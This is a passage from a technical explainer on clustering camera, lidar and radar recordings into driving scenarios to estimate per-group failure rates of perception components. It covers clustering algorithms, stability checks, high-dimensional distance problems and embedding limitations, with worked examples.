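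Single linkage joins all the dry scenes at a distance of 1 and adds H only at 3, so cutting the tree into two groups separates dry from rain. Ward's linkage has to break ties, because all neighbouring dry scenes are equally close. If it works through them in alphabetical order, it returns A to D and E to H, but in reverse order it returns A to C and D to H, so scene D's group depends on the order of the list. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that every method that always merges exactly two groups at a time, whatever its linkage, has this dependence on at least one data set. Exact ties are unusual between measured speeds but common between lists of tags.

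A rare input tends to stay alone until late in a single-linkage tree, where an engineer can spot it. But single linkage also joins two quite different groups as soon as a few intermediate inputs link them. The standard algorithm also scales poorly. According to Schubert, its computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs requires roughly eight times as much computation.

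### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

Density-based methods, such as DBSCAN, find regions where inputs are close together. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of inputs. An input is a *core point* if at least the minimum number of inputs, including itself, lie within the radius. DBSCAN groups core points that lie within the radius of each other, adds other inputs that lie within the radius of a core point, and labels the rest as noise.

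With a radius of 1.6 and a minimum of three, B to F are core points, and A and G are each within the radius of a core point. The dry scenes form a single group and H is noise. The result depends heavily on the radius, since at 0.9 all eight scenes are noise and at 3 they form one group. DBSCAN can find groups of any shape, but a single radius suits only one density. A radius that suits thousands of motorway images may turn every mountain-road image into noise.

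HDBSCAN removes the fixed radius. For every input, it calculates a *core distance*, which is the distance to a chosen neighbour, say the second nearest. It then defines the distance between two inputs as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated inputs further away. H has a core distance of 3.16, while most of the dry scenes have 1. HDBSCAN links all inputs by the shortest possible network and removes the links from longest to shortest, which produces a tree of groups. Among the groups that reach a minimum size, it keeps those that last longest as the links are removed.

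*Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) recommends HDBSCAN as the default choice for clustering because it has few settings and finds groups of different densities. Those settings still determine what counts as rare. *Mapping Hα-Excess Candidate Point Sources in the Southern Hemisphere Using S-PLUS Data* (2025), which applies HDBSCAN to astronomical data, notes that a larger neighbour setting labels more inputs as noise. If the minimum group size is 100, a situation that the car has recorded 60 times cannot form its own group.

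Density also depends on how people recorded the data. Two hundred nearly identical frames from one rainy drive form a dense cluster. A density-based algorithm may label single frames from twenty rainy drives as noise, even though they are better evidence about rain.

### Vector quantisation in an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a short embedding z, and the decoder is trained to rebuild x from z. Vector quantisation adds a *codebook*, a fixed number of learned embeddings called codes. It replaces z with the nearest code c, so the decoder must rebuild x from c alone. Inputs with the same code form a group.

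Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, use this method with 64 codes. Their basic training objective, which the network tries to minimise, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − c‖² + ‖z − sg(c)‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt input and sg ("stop-gradient") tells the training procedure to treat a value as fixed. The part with x̂ rewards accurate rebuilding, the part with sg(z) moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the part with sg(c) moves the encoder's output towards the code.

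The method assigns inputs to groups as k-means does, but the encoder changes during training, so the method learns the distance and the groups together. A group that is compact in the embedding can have almost any shape in the original features. The user chooses the number of codes, the length of the embedding and everything about the two networks. As in k-means, every input, however unusual, receives a code. The networks learn mostly from common inputs, so a poorly reconstructed input may be a useful warning that its code doesn't describe it.

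The method often uses far fewer codes than the user asked for, a problem called *codebook collapse*. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) gives the usual intuition that codes that start near the data receive more updates and keep up with the encoder, while the others fall further behind. It also notes that the cause is not fully understood. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) finds the same problem when the codes are updated by averages, as in k-means, especially with large codebooks.

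A common fix is to reset unused codes. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) replaces a code that has had too few inputs over the last ten training batches with an average of recent encoder outputs. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, instead shift the codes that no input selected to follow the encoder's movement, or transform the whole codebook at once. They report that nearly all the codes were used on a set of face images.

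Checking that every code is used is a weak test of a scenario catalogue, though. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that one code can take nearly all the inputs even when every code is in use. If one of 64 codes takes 90% of the images and the others share the rest equally, the perplexity, a measure of the effective number of codes, is only about 2. An even spread is not necessarily the goal either. Real driving is uneven, so a method that forces equal use may cut ordinary motorway driving into dozens of meaningless groups.

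### Inputs that belong to no group

These are the failure rates an engineer would read off for the eight scenes.

| Method | Groups | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, two groups | A–D and E–H | 0% and 25% |
| Single linkage, two groups | A–G and H | 0% and 100% |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.6 | A–G, with H as noise | 0%, and 100% in the noise |

K-means mixes the failure into a larger cluster. DBSCAN separates it as noise, so a report that lists only the clusters would show a detector with no failures. Statistics software often omits noise from its summaries, which is sensible if the noise consists of measurement errors. In safety analysis, the noise may also include overturned lorries and people in costume, so someone has to examine it.

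Engineers can give k-means or vector quantisation a similar way out by adding a rejection threshold to the assignment rule.

1. Fit the groups on one part of the recordings.
2. Assign the remaining recordings, and for each group find the radius around its centre that contains, say, 99% of them.
3. Place a new input in the group with the nearest centre if it lies within that group's radius. Otherwise put it among the leftovers.

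For the eight scenes, the k-means centres lie at (1.5, 0) and (5.25, 0.75). Suppose both groups have a threshold radius of 2, and the car meets rain at night, with brightness 1 and rain 3. This scene is 3.0 from the dark centre and 4.8 from the bright one. Plain k-means would count it as a dry night, but the threshold rejects it. The threshold also rejects H, which is 2.4 from the centre of its own group.

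An input can also lie between two groups. Its distance to the nearest centre, divided by its distance to the second nearest, approaches 1 near a border. This ratio is 0.28 for A and 0.63 for D, so D's assignment is less certain. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) average such ratios in *Measures of Clustering Quality* to grade a whole clustering. DBSCAN groups have no centres, but a new input can join a group if it lies within the radius of one of the group's core points.

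A strict threshold gives engineers more images to review. Suppose unfamiliar scenes make up 0.05% of a million images, and the rule rejects 80% of them along with 1% of the ordinary images. Only 400 of the 10,395 leftovers are then unfamiliar. A looser threshold shortens the list but puts more unfamiliar scenes into groups whose failure rates don't apply to them. Engineers can cluster the leftovers again or inspect a random sample.

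### Choosing the number of groups from the distances

The most familiar method is to run k-means for several values of k, plot the sum of squared distances, and look for a knee (or "elbow") where the curve flattens. For the eight scenes, the lowest sums for one to four groups are 43.75, 14.5, 7 and 3. The knee is at two groups, and that grouping puts the cloudburst among the bright dry scenes.

A knee also appears when there are no groups. If inputs are spread evenly along a line, cutting it into k equal pieces divides the sum by k², so a sum of 100 for one group falls to 25, 11 and 6 for two, three and four groups. Schubert tested eight ways of finding the knee automatically. On data with 25 groups they returned anything from 3 to 38, and on evenly spread data they found four to six. The knee's apparent position also depends on the scale of the axes. Schubert wants researchers to abandon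 the method, which seems right for safety work.

The *silhouette* compares each input's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the input fits its group well, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. Engineers average the values and pick the k with the highest average. For the eight scenes, the two k-means groups score 0.47. Two solutions with three groups tie under k-means, and the one with the higher silhouette scores 0.43. Separating dry from rain scores only 0.32, partly because an input that forms its own group scores 0 by convention. Choosing k by silhouette therefore also selects the grouping that dilutes the failure. This method can never select a single group, because b is defined only when there is another group.

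In Schubert's tests, the silhouette chose 21 groups on a data set with 25 because it merged groups that touched. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra centre, chose the right number on all five toy data sets. These results may not carry over to sensor recordings, and Schubert shows that even on toy data the "right" number can depend on the purpose. On the data set with 25 groups, eight groups gave the largest structural improvement and 25 gave the finest valid division.

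### Agreement with expert labels at an intersection

Experts can also label some recordings and check whether the clusters match the labels. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022) did this in *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, using drone recordings of Bendplatz, an intersection without traffic lights in Aachen. They kept encounters in which two road users' paths came within a metre of each other and the users passed within three seconds of each other. This left 369 scenarios between two vehicles. They converted each scenario into a set of grids, 32 metres across, with the positions, speeds and accelerations around one car.

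An earlier rule-based program, written for this intersection, supplied ten labels such as "follow" and "branch", including a "special" category for cases such as illegal U-turns. Weber and colleagues measured each cluster's purity, the share of its scenarios that carried its most common label, and averaged it over the clusters, weighted by size. Putting all 369 scenarios in a single cluster would score 35%, because 130 of them were "follow".

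Agglomerative clustering beat k-means at every number of clusters, and DBSCAN did much worse than both. Purity rose by about 20% between four and five clusters, and levelled off at 84% with 41 clusters. The k-means results fluctuated because each run depended on its starting centres. Weber and colleagues suggest at least five clusters and treat the plateau as a reasonable upper limit, since each additional cluster means more testing.

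In their 20-cluster result, purity was 76% overall but varied widely between clusters. One cluster of 49 scenarios reached 98%, while a cluster of 26 reached only 35% because it mixed cars following each other with cars turning. With 32 clusters, those scenarios separated almost perfectly. A safety engineer who had stopped at 20 clusters would have had a single failure rate for following and turning.

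The jump at five is more informative than the plateau at 41, because cutting an agglomerative tree further can never lower purity, and 369 clusters of one scenario each would score 100%. At 41 clusters, the average cluster has nine members. Weber and colleagues also used the labels to choose the algorithm and its linkage, and they acknowledge that the labels are not ground truth. The figure of 41 therefore describes one intersection with one set of features, which include nothing about light or weather, and does not show how many scenario groups a city needs.

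DBSCAN's poor score also needs careful interpretation, because the comparison measures how well a method reproduces an existing catalogue. A team looking for events missing from the catalogue, such as an illegal U-turn, might still prefer a method that sets unusual cases aside.

### Stability

A grouping that changes whenever the data change slightly is a poor basis for a safety argument. Engineers can test for this by drawing two random subsets of the recordings, clustering each with the same settings, and comparing the groups on the recordings that both subsets contain. They repeat this many times for each number of groups, k, and prefer values of k for which the groups agree. They should sample whole drives rather than individual frames, because near-identical frames in both subsets make any grouping look stable.

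The usual measure of agreement is the *adjusted Rand index*, which counts pairs of inputs:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. E is the number expected by chance for groups of these sizes, and M is the average of the number of pairs together in the first grouping and the number together in the second. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0.

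The two k-means results for the eight scenes differ only in where they put D. One puts 12 pairs of scenes in the same group, the other puts 13, and 9 of those pairs are together in both, so S is 9. There are 28 possible pairs, so E is 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.6, M is 12.5, and the index is 0.49. Comparing the better k-means result with DBSCAN's, with the noise counted as a group, gives S = 9 and E = 12 × 21 / 28 = 9. The index is exactly 0, so the two methods agree no better than chance about which of these scenes belong together.

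On large data sets, the index can stay high even when a small group that matters for safety disappears. Suppose 10,000 images fall into groups of 5,000, 4,950 and 50, and in the next run the 50 are merged into the group of 4,950. The index is still 0.99. If the 50 images show rainy nights, their group matters more for safety than the other two. Engineers should therefore also check each group separately and record how often its members stay together across runs.

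A stable grouping isn't necessarily right, since an algorithm can divide the data in the same unhelpful way every time. Roßberg and colleagues used a more specific test, checking whether scenarios stayed in their groups after a change that should not matter. They took 16,768 scenarios from recordings of three-lane German motorways, each with a car that stays in its lane and then changes lanes, and divided them into 64 groups by vector quantisation. Then they added a distant car to 50 scenarios, driving at constant speed and chosen to have no influence on the lane change.

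Without further guidance, only 6.8% did. Roßberg and colleagues then trained the network on two additional tasks. Using only the code, it had to predict the type of manoeuvre, as labelled by a set of rules, and how strongly each surrounding vehicle influenced the car, as calculated by a physical model of repulsion between road users. This raised the share to 56.8%. When they grouped the encoder's output with k-means instead of using the codes, the added tasks raised the share only from 9.1% to 18.2%. With agglomerative clustering, the share rose from 6.8% to 25%.

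The improvement is large, but more than four in ten scenarios still changed group because of an irrelevant car. The rates come from the training data, and they match 3 and 25 successes out of 44 more closely than any whole number out of 50. The study also reports that the groups mixed far fewer manoeuvres after the change, but this evidence is weaker because the measure relies on the part of the network that predicts the manoeuvre. That part was untrained in the run without guidance, so its predictions would have looked mixed whatever the groups contained.

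In another of their experiments, expert rules outperformed clustering. A person had marked 119 changes of behaviour in the paths of 100 vehicles. Rules based on acceleration and sideways movement found 109 of them, with 38 false alarms. A separate clustering network, which signalled a change whenever a car's successive snippets fell into different groups, found 86, with 199 false alarms. Clustering adds little to detecting manoeuvres that people can already define. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of categories and found that more categories need more data to fill them.

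### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that no algorithm which turns distances into a single partition can have all of three reasonable properties. This suggests that no such algorithm can avoid all these choices.

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, for instance by changing metres to feet, does not change the groups.
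- *Richness*: every possible partition of the inputs is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

Consistency is the most debatable condition. Suppose an algorithm has found one group of night scenes. A better camera then makes all street-lit scenes look nearly identical to each other, and all unlit scenes nearly identical to each other, but leaves the distance between lit and unlit scenes unchanged. Consistency requires the algorithm to keep one night group, even though that group now contains two obvious groups.

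An algorithm can have any two of the properties. One with a fixed number of groups lacks richness because it cannot return any other number. Cutting a single-linkage tree at a fixed distance is not scale-invariant. That may be acceptable if the distance has a physical meaning, such as a two-metre difference in the gap to a pedestrian, because an engineer can justify the threshold and convert it when the units change.

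Ackerman and Ben-David attribute the theorem largely to the way Kleinberg set up the problem, and disagree with the view, sometimes drawn from it, that clustering has no sound basis. They turn the three properties into requirements on a score for clusterings. For example, tightening a group must not lower the clustering's score, though a different clustering may now score higher. Several natural scores, including the average ratio of distances described above, satisfy all three requirements.

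Kuroda and colleagues keep the algorithm but let it return a tree, so the night group can remain with the lit and unlit groups inside it. They show that infinitely many methods satisfy the tree versions of the properties, including a form of single linkage that can merge several groups at once. Corresponding forms of Ward's, average and complete linkage do not satisfy them. The methods that do can differ greatly, but their trees all contain the groups that are sufficiently well separated.

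The theorem rules out a universal method that needs no decision from the user. It does not show that a particular grouping of a data set is wrong, and it does not justify an arbitrary one. It is also not an argument against Ward's linkage at Bendplatz, where the groups should be judged by whether they serve the test plan. The work on trees suggests that it is useful to keep the tree and report failure rates at more than one level. The report would then keep the rainy nights as one group and show lit and unlit roads separately within it.

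### Refitting the groups on new data

Engineers rerun the clustering as the fleet records more data, and one new recording can change the result. If the car meets light rain in daylight, with brightness 6 and rain 1.5, the new scene lies 1.5 from both G and H, and DBSCAN with the same settings joins all nine scenes into one group. The failure in H, which used to stand alone, now appears as an 11% failure rate in a mostly dry group, assuming the detector works in the new scene.

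Refitting can also reverse a test result. Suppose the limit for every group is a failure rate of 3%.

| | Old groups | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 failures in 1,000 tests: 1.0% | 50 failures in 1,200 tests: 4.2% |
| Group 2 | 50 failures in 1,000 tests: 5.0% | 10 failures in 800 tests: 1.3% |

The only change is that 200 tests, including 40 failures, moved from group 2 to group 1. The detector and its overall failure rate of 3% are unchanged, yet group 2 now passes and group 1 fails. Each group's share of operation also changes, so the old shares can't be combined with the new failure rates. Group numbers may not carry over between runs either, so the new group 7 may have nothing in common with the old one.

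When the groups change, the individual test results remain valid as long as the component has not changed, but the rates per group must be recalculated. Engineers who kept the original inputs can assign them to the new groups and recalculate the rates, but those who kept only the rates per group have to test again. If they have also retrained the embedding network, they must first recompute all the embeddings and set new rejection thresholds, because the old distances no longer apply.

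It makes sense to freeze and version the assignment rule for each release of the component, like any other part of the safety evidence. Engineers then use the frozen rule to assign new recordings to groups, and a growing share of inputs that fit no group is a good reason to refit. After refitting, a table of how many inputs moved from each old group to each new one lets a reviewer trace every changed rate. Engineers who choose among several new groupings after seeing the failures also need fresh test data, because they could otherwise pick, even unintentionally, the grouping in which every group passes.

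## What goes wrong with camera, lidar and radar data

The eight scenes in the earlier examples had two features each, so anyone could check the distances between scenes by hand. A single 1920 by 1080 colour image contains about 6.2 million brightness values. Many cars also carry lidar, which measures physical distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures physical distance and speed with radio waves. Clustering algorithms can still group such data, but the distances between scenes that they use may have little to do with whether the component fails.

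### Distances become nearly equal

If every input is a list of d independent numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the distance between two random inputs behaves as follows.

1. In one coordinate, the squared difference has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180.
2. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so it has a mean of d/6 and a variance of 7d/180.
3. The distance is the square root of that sum. For large d, its mean is about √(d/6), or 0.41√d. Its standard deviation is about √(7d/180) / (2√(d/6)), which is 0.24 whatever the value of d.
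4. The spread relative to the mean is therefore about 0.24 / (0.41√d) = 0.59/√d.

As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random inputs vary less relative to their average, an effect called *distance concentration*. With 100 dimensions, two random inputs are typically 4.1 ± 0.24 apart, a variation of 6%. With 10,000 dimensions, they are typically 41 ± 0.24 apart, a variation of only 0.6%. Sensor noise that changes each distance by 1% can then reorder most of an input's neighbours, which may change the groups.

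*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved a much more general result. It concerns the distances from a new input to a fixed number of recorded ones, each divided by the average distance. If the variance of these ratios shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, the farthest recording ends up almost as close as the nearest, with a probability approaching 1. The coordinates need not be independent. In simulations with a million points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. Data with correlations between all the dimensions behaved almost the same. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same decay for four different distributions, once the data had a common scale.

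Using Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, helps a little. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) measures contrast as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. For evenly spread data, contrast falls in proportion to 1/√d for every distance in the family the paper examines, but it is larger for Manhattan distance than for straight-line distance. In the paper's trials with ten random points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave more contrast 97.1% of the time. In the example above, it would raise the relative spread from 0.59/√d to 0.71/√d. That is a 20% increase, but at 10,000 dimensions both figures are divided by 100. More contrast also does not make a distance more relevant to failures.

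Concentration also creates *hubs*, inputs that become the nearest neighbours of many others without necessarily resembling them, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains. If the assignment rule uses the nearest recorded image, one hub could draw many unrelated scenes into its group.

Beyer and colleagues found that high-dimensional distances can still identify a meaningful nearest cluster if the data form tight clusters and a new input falls inside one of them. But if the input falls outside all of them, choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem as choosing the nearest neighbour. Unfamiliar scenes fall outside the clusters, so a rule that always assigns an input to the nearest group is least reliable when a car encounters one.

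### How far lower-dimensional structure helps

The usual reply is that sensor data are not independent random numbers. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a street scene can vary in far fewer ways than its pixels could. The number of directions in which data vary is their *intrinsic dimension*. In one of Beyer and colleagues' simulations, the points lay on a flat plane in a space of up to 100 dimensions, and their distances had as much contrast as those in one- or two-dimensional data.

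In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections, which is roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. Their method relies on how fast the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. In m dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵐ. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. They also tested the method on artificial images that could vary in at most ten ways, and the estimates were close to ten.

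As a rough estimate from the formula above, the relative spread would be 0.15% with 150,528 independent dimensions and 9% to 12% with 26 to 43. That is a large improvement, but the contrast in Beyer and colleagues' simulations had already fallen to a factor of four at 20 dimensions. Low dimension makes distances between images usable, but not as dependable as distances on a map.

Poor light can remove much of this benefit. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale models of a city, a forest, a desert and countryside at six light levels. A mechanical stage repeated each movement precisely, so the frames differed only in lighting. The estimated dimension of the raw images was about 2 to 3 in the reference light and did not change under a full moon. It rose to about 7 and then 20 at darker levels, and reached 31 to 36 under a moonless, overcast sky. Camera noise caused the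 increase by adding random directions, not greater variety in the scenes, and the correlation between a dark frame and its well-lit counterpart dropped to 0.23.

Rueff and colleagues rely on the trend more than on the values, because the estimators are sensitive to noise. Their darkest levels also have only natural light, whereas a car has headlamps. The trend is still a concern for a pedestrian detector that fails mostly at night, because distances become least informative among the images that engineers most need to tell apart.

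In the same experiment, frames from different film sequences were typically 2.44 times as far apart as frames from the same sequence, even when Rueff and colleagues compared embeddings instead of pixels. A clustering algorithm could therefore group a fleet's recordings by drive instead of by scenario, and the result would still look like tidy scenario groups. Listing the drives in each cluster is an easy way to check for this.

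### Close in the data, far apart in risk

Even a distance with plenty of contrast can measure the wrong thing. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers 1,000 of the 2,073,600 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, or about 0.05%. If the image is in shades of grey from 0 to 255 and the pedestrian differs from the background by 100 levels in every pixel, removing her moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(1,000 × 100²) ≈ 3,162.

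If a cloud darkens the whole image by 10 levels, the image moves by √(2,073,600 × 10²) = 14,400, more than four times as far as when the pedestrian is removed. A raw pixel distance therefore puts the street with the pedestrian closer to the same street without her than to the same scene under a cloud. Even a uniform change of 2.2 levels, which few people would notice, moves the image as far as removing her does. Yet her presence determines whether there is anyone for the detector to miss, and the cloud may not affect detection at all.

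Subtracting each image's average brightness before comparing images cancels a uniform change in brightness, but not moving shadows, reflections on wet asphalt or the shift of every tree and kerb as the car drives forward. More recordings do not help, because each new pair of images has the same imbalance.

### What embeddings repair and what they lose

An embedding from a trained network removes much of the influence of lighting, because the network has learned to recognise a photograph's content in varied light. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that nearest neighbours found by comparing embeddings are more alike than those found by comparing pixels, although high dimension still affects the distances. For Rueff and colleagues' darkest images, the estimated dimension was about 25 for embeddings, compared with 31 to 36 for pixels, so the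 network had filtered out some of the noise.

The best-documented problem is the loss of small objects. Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a widely used network trained to match photographs with captions. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke CLIP embeddings down into weighted concepts and found that "dog" was no longer among the high-weight concepts when a dog moved from the centre of a picture to its edge. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP barely located a person when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the image. Object size also matters. *QLIP* (2025) describes CLIP as biased towards features of one medium scale because it was trained on images of a fixed scale.

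Crowded scenes make this worse. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image's embedding moves further from the label of each object as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the image's embedding is about as far from those labels as the embedding of random noise is. A city street easily contains more than eight objects.

The embeddings do retain some of this information. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers could recover the attributes of individual objects from image embeddings with an accuracy of about 0.9 for two objects and 0.6 for many, which is well above chance. But a classifier learns which numbers in the embedding to use, while a clustering distance adds up the differences in all of them, so a small difference caused by a pedestrian has little effect on it. None of these results comes from a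 driving camera, but the bias towards large, central objects is worrying for a component that has to find small ones near the kerb.

Embeddings of single images also lose information about distance. An adult 1.8 metres tall at 60 metres and a child 1.2 metres tall at 40 metres have the same height in the image, but a car at 50 km/h would reach the adult in 4.3 seconds and the child in 2.9. The background may give a clue to the distance, but the embedding need not preserve that clue.

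Timing is missing simply because one image does not show whether the pedestrian is stepping onto the road or back from it. Timing faults are not visible in individual images either. If the camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the lidar's, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

Sensor faults can disappear from embeddings for the same reason that noise does. A network that has learned to ignore slight blur will produce similar embeddings for images from a clean lens and a slightly dirty one, even if the dirt makes the detector fail. Engineers can store range, speed, exposure time and the sensor's error messages alongside the embedding, provided they scale these few numbers so that the hundreds in the embedding do not outweigh them.

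### Cropping around the object

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that handles small objects by clustering individual detections instead of whole images.

1. For every missed object, false alarm and correct detection, it cuts out the object's box and a surrounding region twice the size.
2. A general image network computes embeddings of both, averaged over three slightly different crops, and the tool joins the two embeddings.
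3. A method called UMAP compresses the embeddings of the misses and false alarms to ten numbers each.
4. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups among them and leaves the rest as noise.
5. The tool adds nearby correct detections to each group and calculates the group's precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found).

If "twice the size" means twice the width and height, the pedestrian's box fills a quarter of the crop, compared with 0.05% of the full image. Two people in the same photograph become separate inputs, so a person the detector missed has a separate embedding from one it found.

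Six engineers with driver-assistance experience tried the tool on four detectors, using everyday photographs from the PASCAL collection. For the car detector it returned 13 groups, including one at airports and one with motorcycles, where precision was only 0.12. Yan and colleagues then retrained the person detector, giving extra weight to training images that resembled eight problem groups. Its mean average precision, an overall score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788. The same extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the photographs used to find the problem groups also appear to have been used to compute the final score.

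Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a small detection may contain too little context, which makes the groups inconsistent. Distant pedestrians are therefore still a problem. Enlarging a small crop to the network's input size also removes information about how large the object appeared in the image, which is another clue to its distance.

Engineers also cannot use cropping to assign a missed pedestrian to a group during operation. Cropping needs a box around the pedestrian, and since the detector has not produced one, a person has to draw it when labelling the image afterwards.

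The groups' error rates also depend on the tool's rule for adding correct detections. The tool adds a correct detection to a group if it is closer to the nearest member than members are, on average, to their own nearest neighbours. Suppose a group has ten misses with an average nearest-neighbour distance of 1, and that ten correct detections are 0.9 from their nearest miss and another 40 are 1.1 from theirs. The rule adds only the first ten, so recall is 50%. With a limit of 1.2, it would add all 50, and recall would be 83%. Such a group is useful for finding images to inspect, but its recall is not the detector's success rate in a fixed part of the operational input space.

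### What UMAP and t-SNE do to groups

UMAP and the older t-SNE both compress embeddings to a few numbers, often two so that engineers can plot them. UMAP first links each input to its k nearest neighbours. The link to a neighbour at distance D has the weight

w = exp(−(D − ρ)/σ)

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σ separately for each input so that its weights always add up to the same total. It then arranges the points in the smaller space, pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked ones apart.

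This evens out density, because if every distance within a group becomes ten times larger, so do ρ and σ, and the weights do not change. Two hundred near-identical frames and two hundred frames of very different mountain roads can therefore look equally dense. The formula in t-SNE is different but also adapts its scale to each point. Evening out density may help DBSCAN, which struggles with uneven densities, but it hides how varied a group is.

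UMAP can also hide outliers. A point's nearest neighbour has D = ρ, so the link to it always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. Among the eight scenes, the cloudburst H is 3 away from its nearest neighbour, G, while the dry scenes are 1 away from theirs. UMAP still links H to G as strongly as it links A to B. DBSCAN labelled H as noise in the original data, but after the reduction H may look like an ordinary member of the group.

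Distances between groups are unreliable too, because both methods mainly preserve neighbours. A wide gap in a plot need not mean a large difference. Suppose a car has recorded thousands of images by day and by night but few at dusk. Few links cross the thin region, and the methods push unlinked points apart, which can widen the region into a clean gap and make one continuous population look like two. With a small k, the methods can even show groups in random points, because they exaggerate small accidental clumps.

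Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, found that photographs of faces formed clearer clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots than under principal component analysis, an older method that mainly preserves ordinary distances. They took this as a sign that engineers should measure closeness along the low-dimensional structure of the data. The plots are weak evidence, since t-SNE and UMAP can show separate clusters in data that have no separate groups.

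Yu and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They linked photographs to their nearest neighbours, then divided the number of links inside a set by the number of photographs in it. This measure always rose when they narrowed the set from all faces to a category such as men with blond hair, as it should for more similar faces, but the ordinary variance sometimes failed to fall.

Engineers can test whether a reduction has created or split groups in three ways.

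- They can repeat it with different random seeds, neighbour settings and starting layouts, and compare the resulting groups with the adjusted Rand index. Changing only the seed is too lenient, because common UMAP software starts every run from a layout that it calculates from the data.
- They can run the same procedure on structureless control data, such as random points with the same averages and correlations as the embeddings. If it finds 14 groups in the recordings and 11 in the control data, the number of groups is no evidence of real structure.
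- They can go back to the unreduced embeddings and check how many of each image's nearest neighbours are still its neighbours after the reduction. If a continuous chain of similar images connects two groups there, the reduction has probably split one population.

No single test is enough, since a false gap at dusk could appear with every random seed. It also matters what the images show. In VISLIX, one engineer noticed a dense region on a two-dimensional UMAP plot that HDBSCAN had not returned as a group. The plot alone could not establish that the region was real, but its photographs showed people with horses, and the detector's precision there was 0.32. UMAP can be very useful for this kind of search. The next section describes a comparison of 99 ways to group known failures, in which UMAP also did well.

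### Different outcomes within one cluster

Even a perfect cluster can contain both inputs that the component handles correctly and inputs that it doesn't. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its score reaches 0.5, and a pedestrian scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next, almost identical frame. Any sensible clustering puts the two frames together, but the detector reports the pedestrian only in the first.

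The direction of a change can matter far more than its size. For example, a detector's score might be a weighted sum of all 2,073,600 pixels in an image, with weights of equal size but different signs. If every pixel changes by one level, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 1,440 times the effect of one pixel. If each pixel instead changes by one level in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up to 2,073,600 times that of one pixel. Both altered images are at a distance of 1,440 from the original, but the second change has about 1,440 times the effect of the first. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave much like a weighted sum when the changes are small.

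If engineers can prove that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, they can guarantee that images close enough to a tested one get the same answer. An image with a score of 0.8 is 0.3 above the threshold, so every image within 0.3/L of it also stays above the threshold. That radius has to be small in pixel distance, because a working detector must change its answer when the pedestrian disappears, and in the earlier example this moves the image by only 3,162. A cluster that contains the same scene in sunshine and under a cloud is at least 14,400 across, so a radius that small cannot cover it.

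A scenario group therefore has a failure rate that engineers must estimate from several tests, and one success does not show that the other members would also succeed. Engineers can also check how well distance predicts failures inside the group. If 20% of the images in a group fail, two random members have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If nearest neighbours also differ about 32% of the time, distance in this group does not help predict failure. If neighbours differ only 5% of the time, the failures are close together and the group is worth splitting. Splitting until every group has a single outcome is impractical because it creates far too many small groups. The same problem arises with reliability models.

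### Sequences and combined sensors

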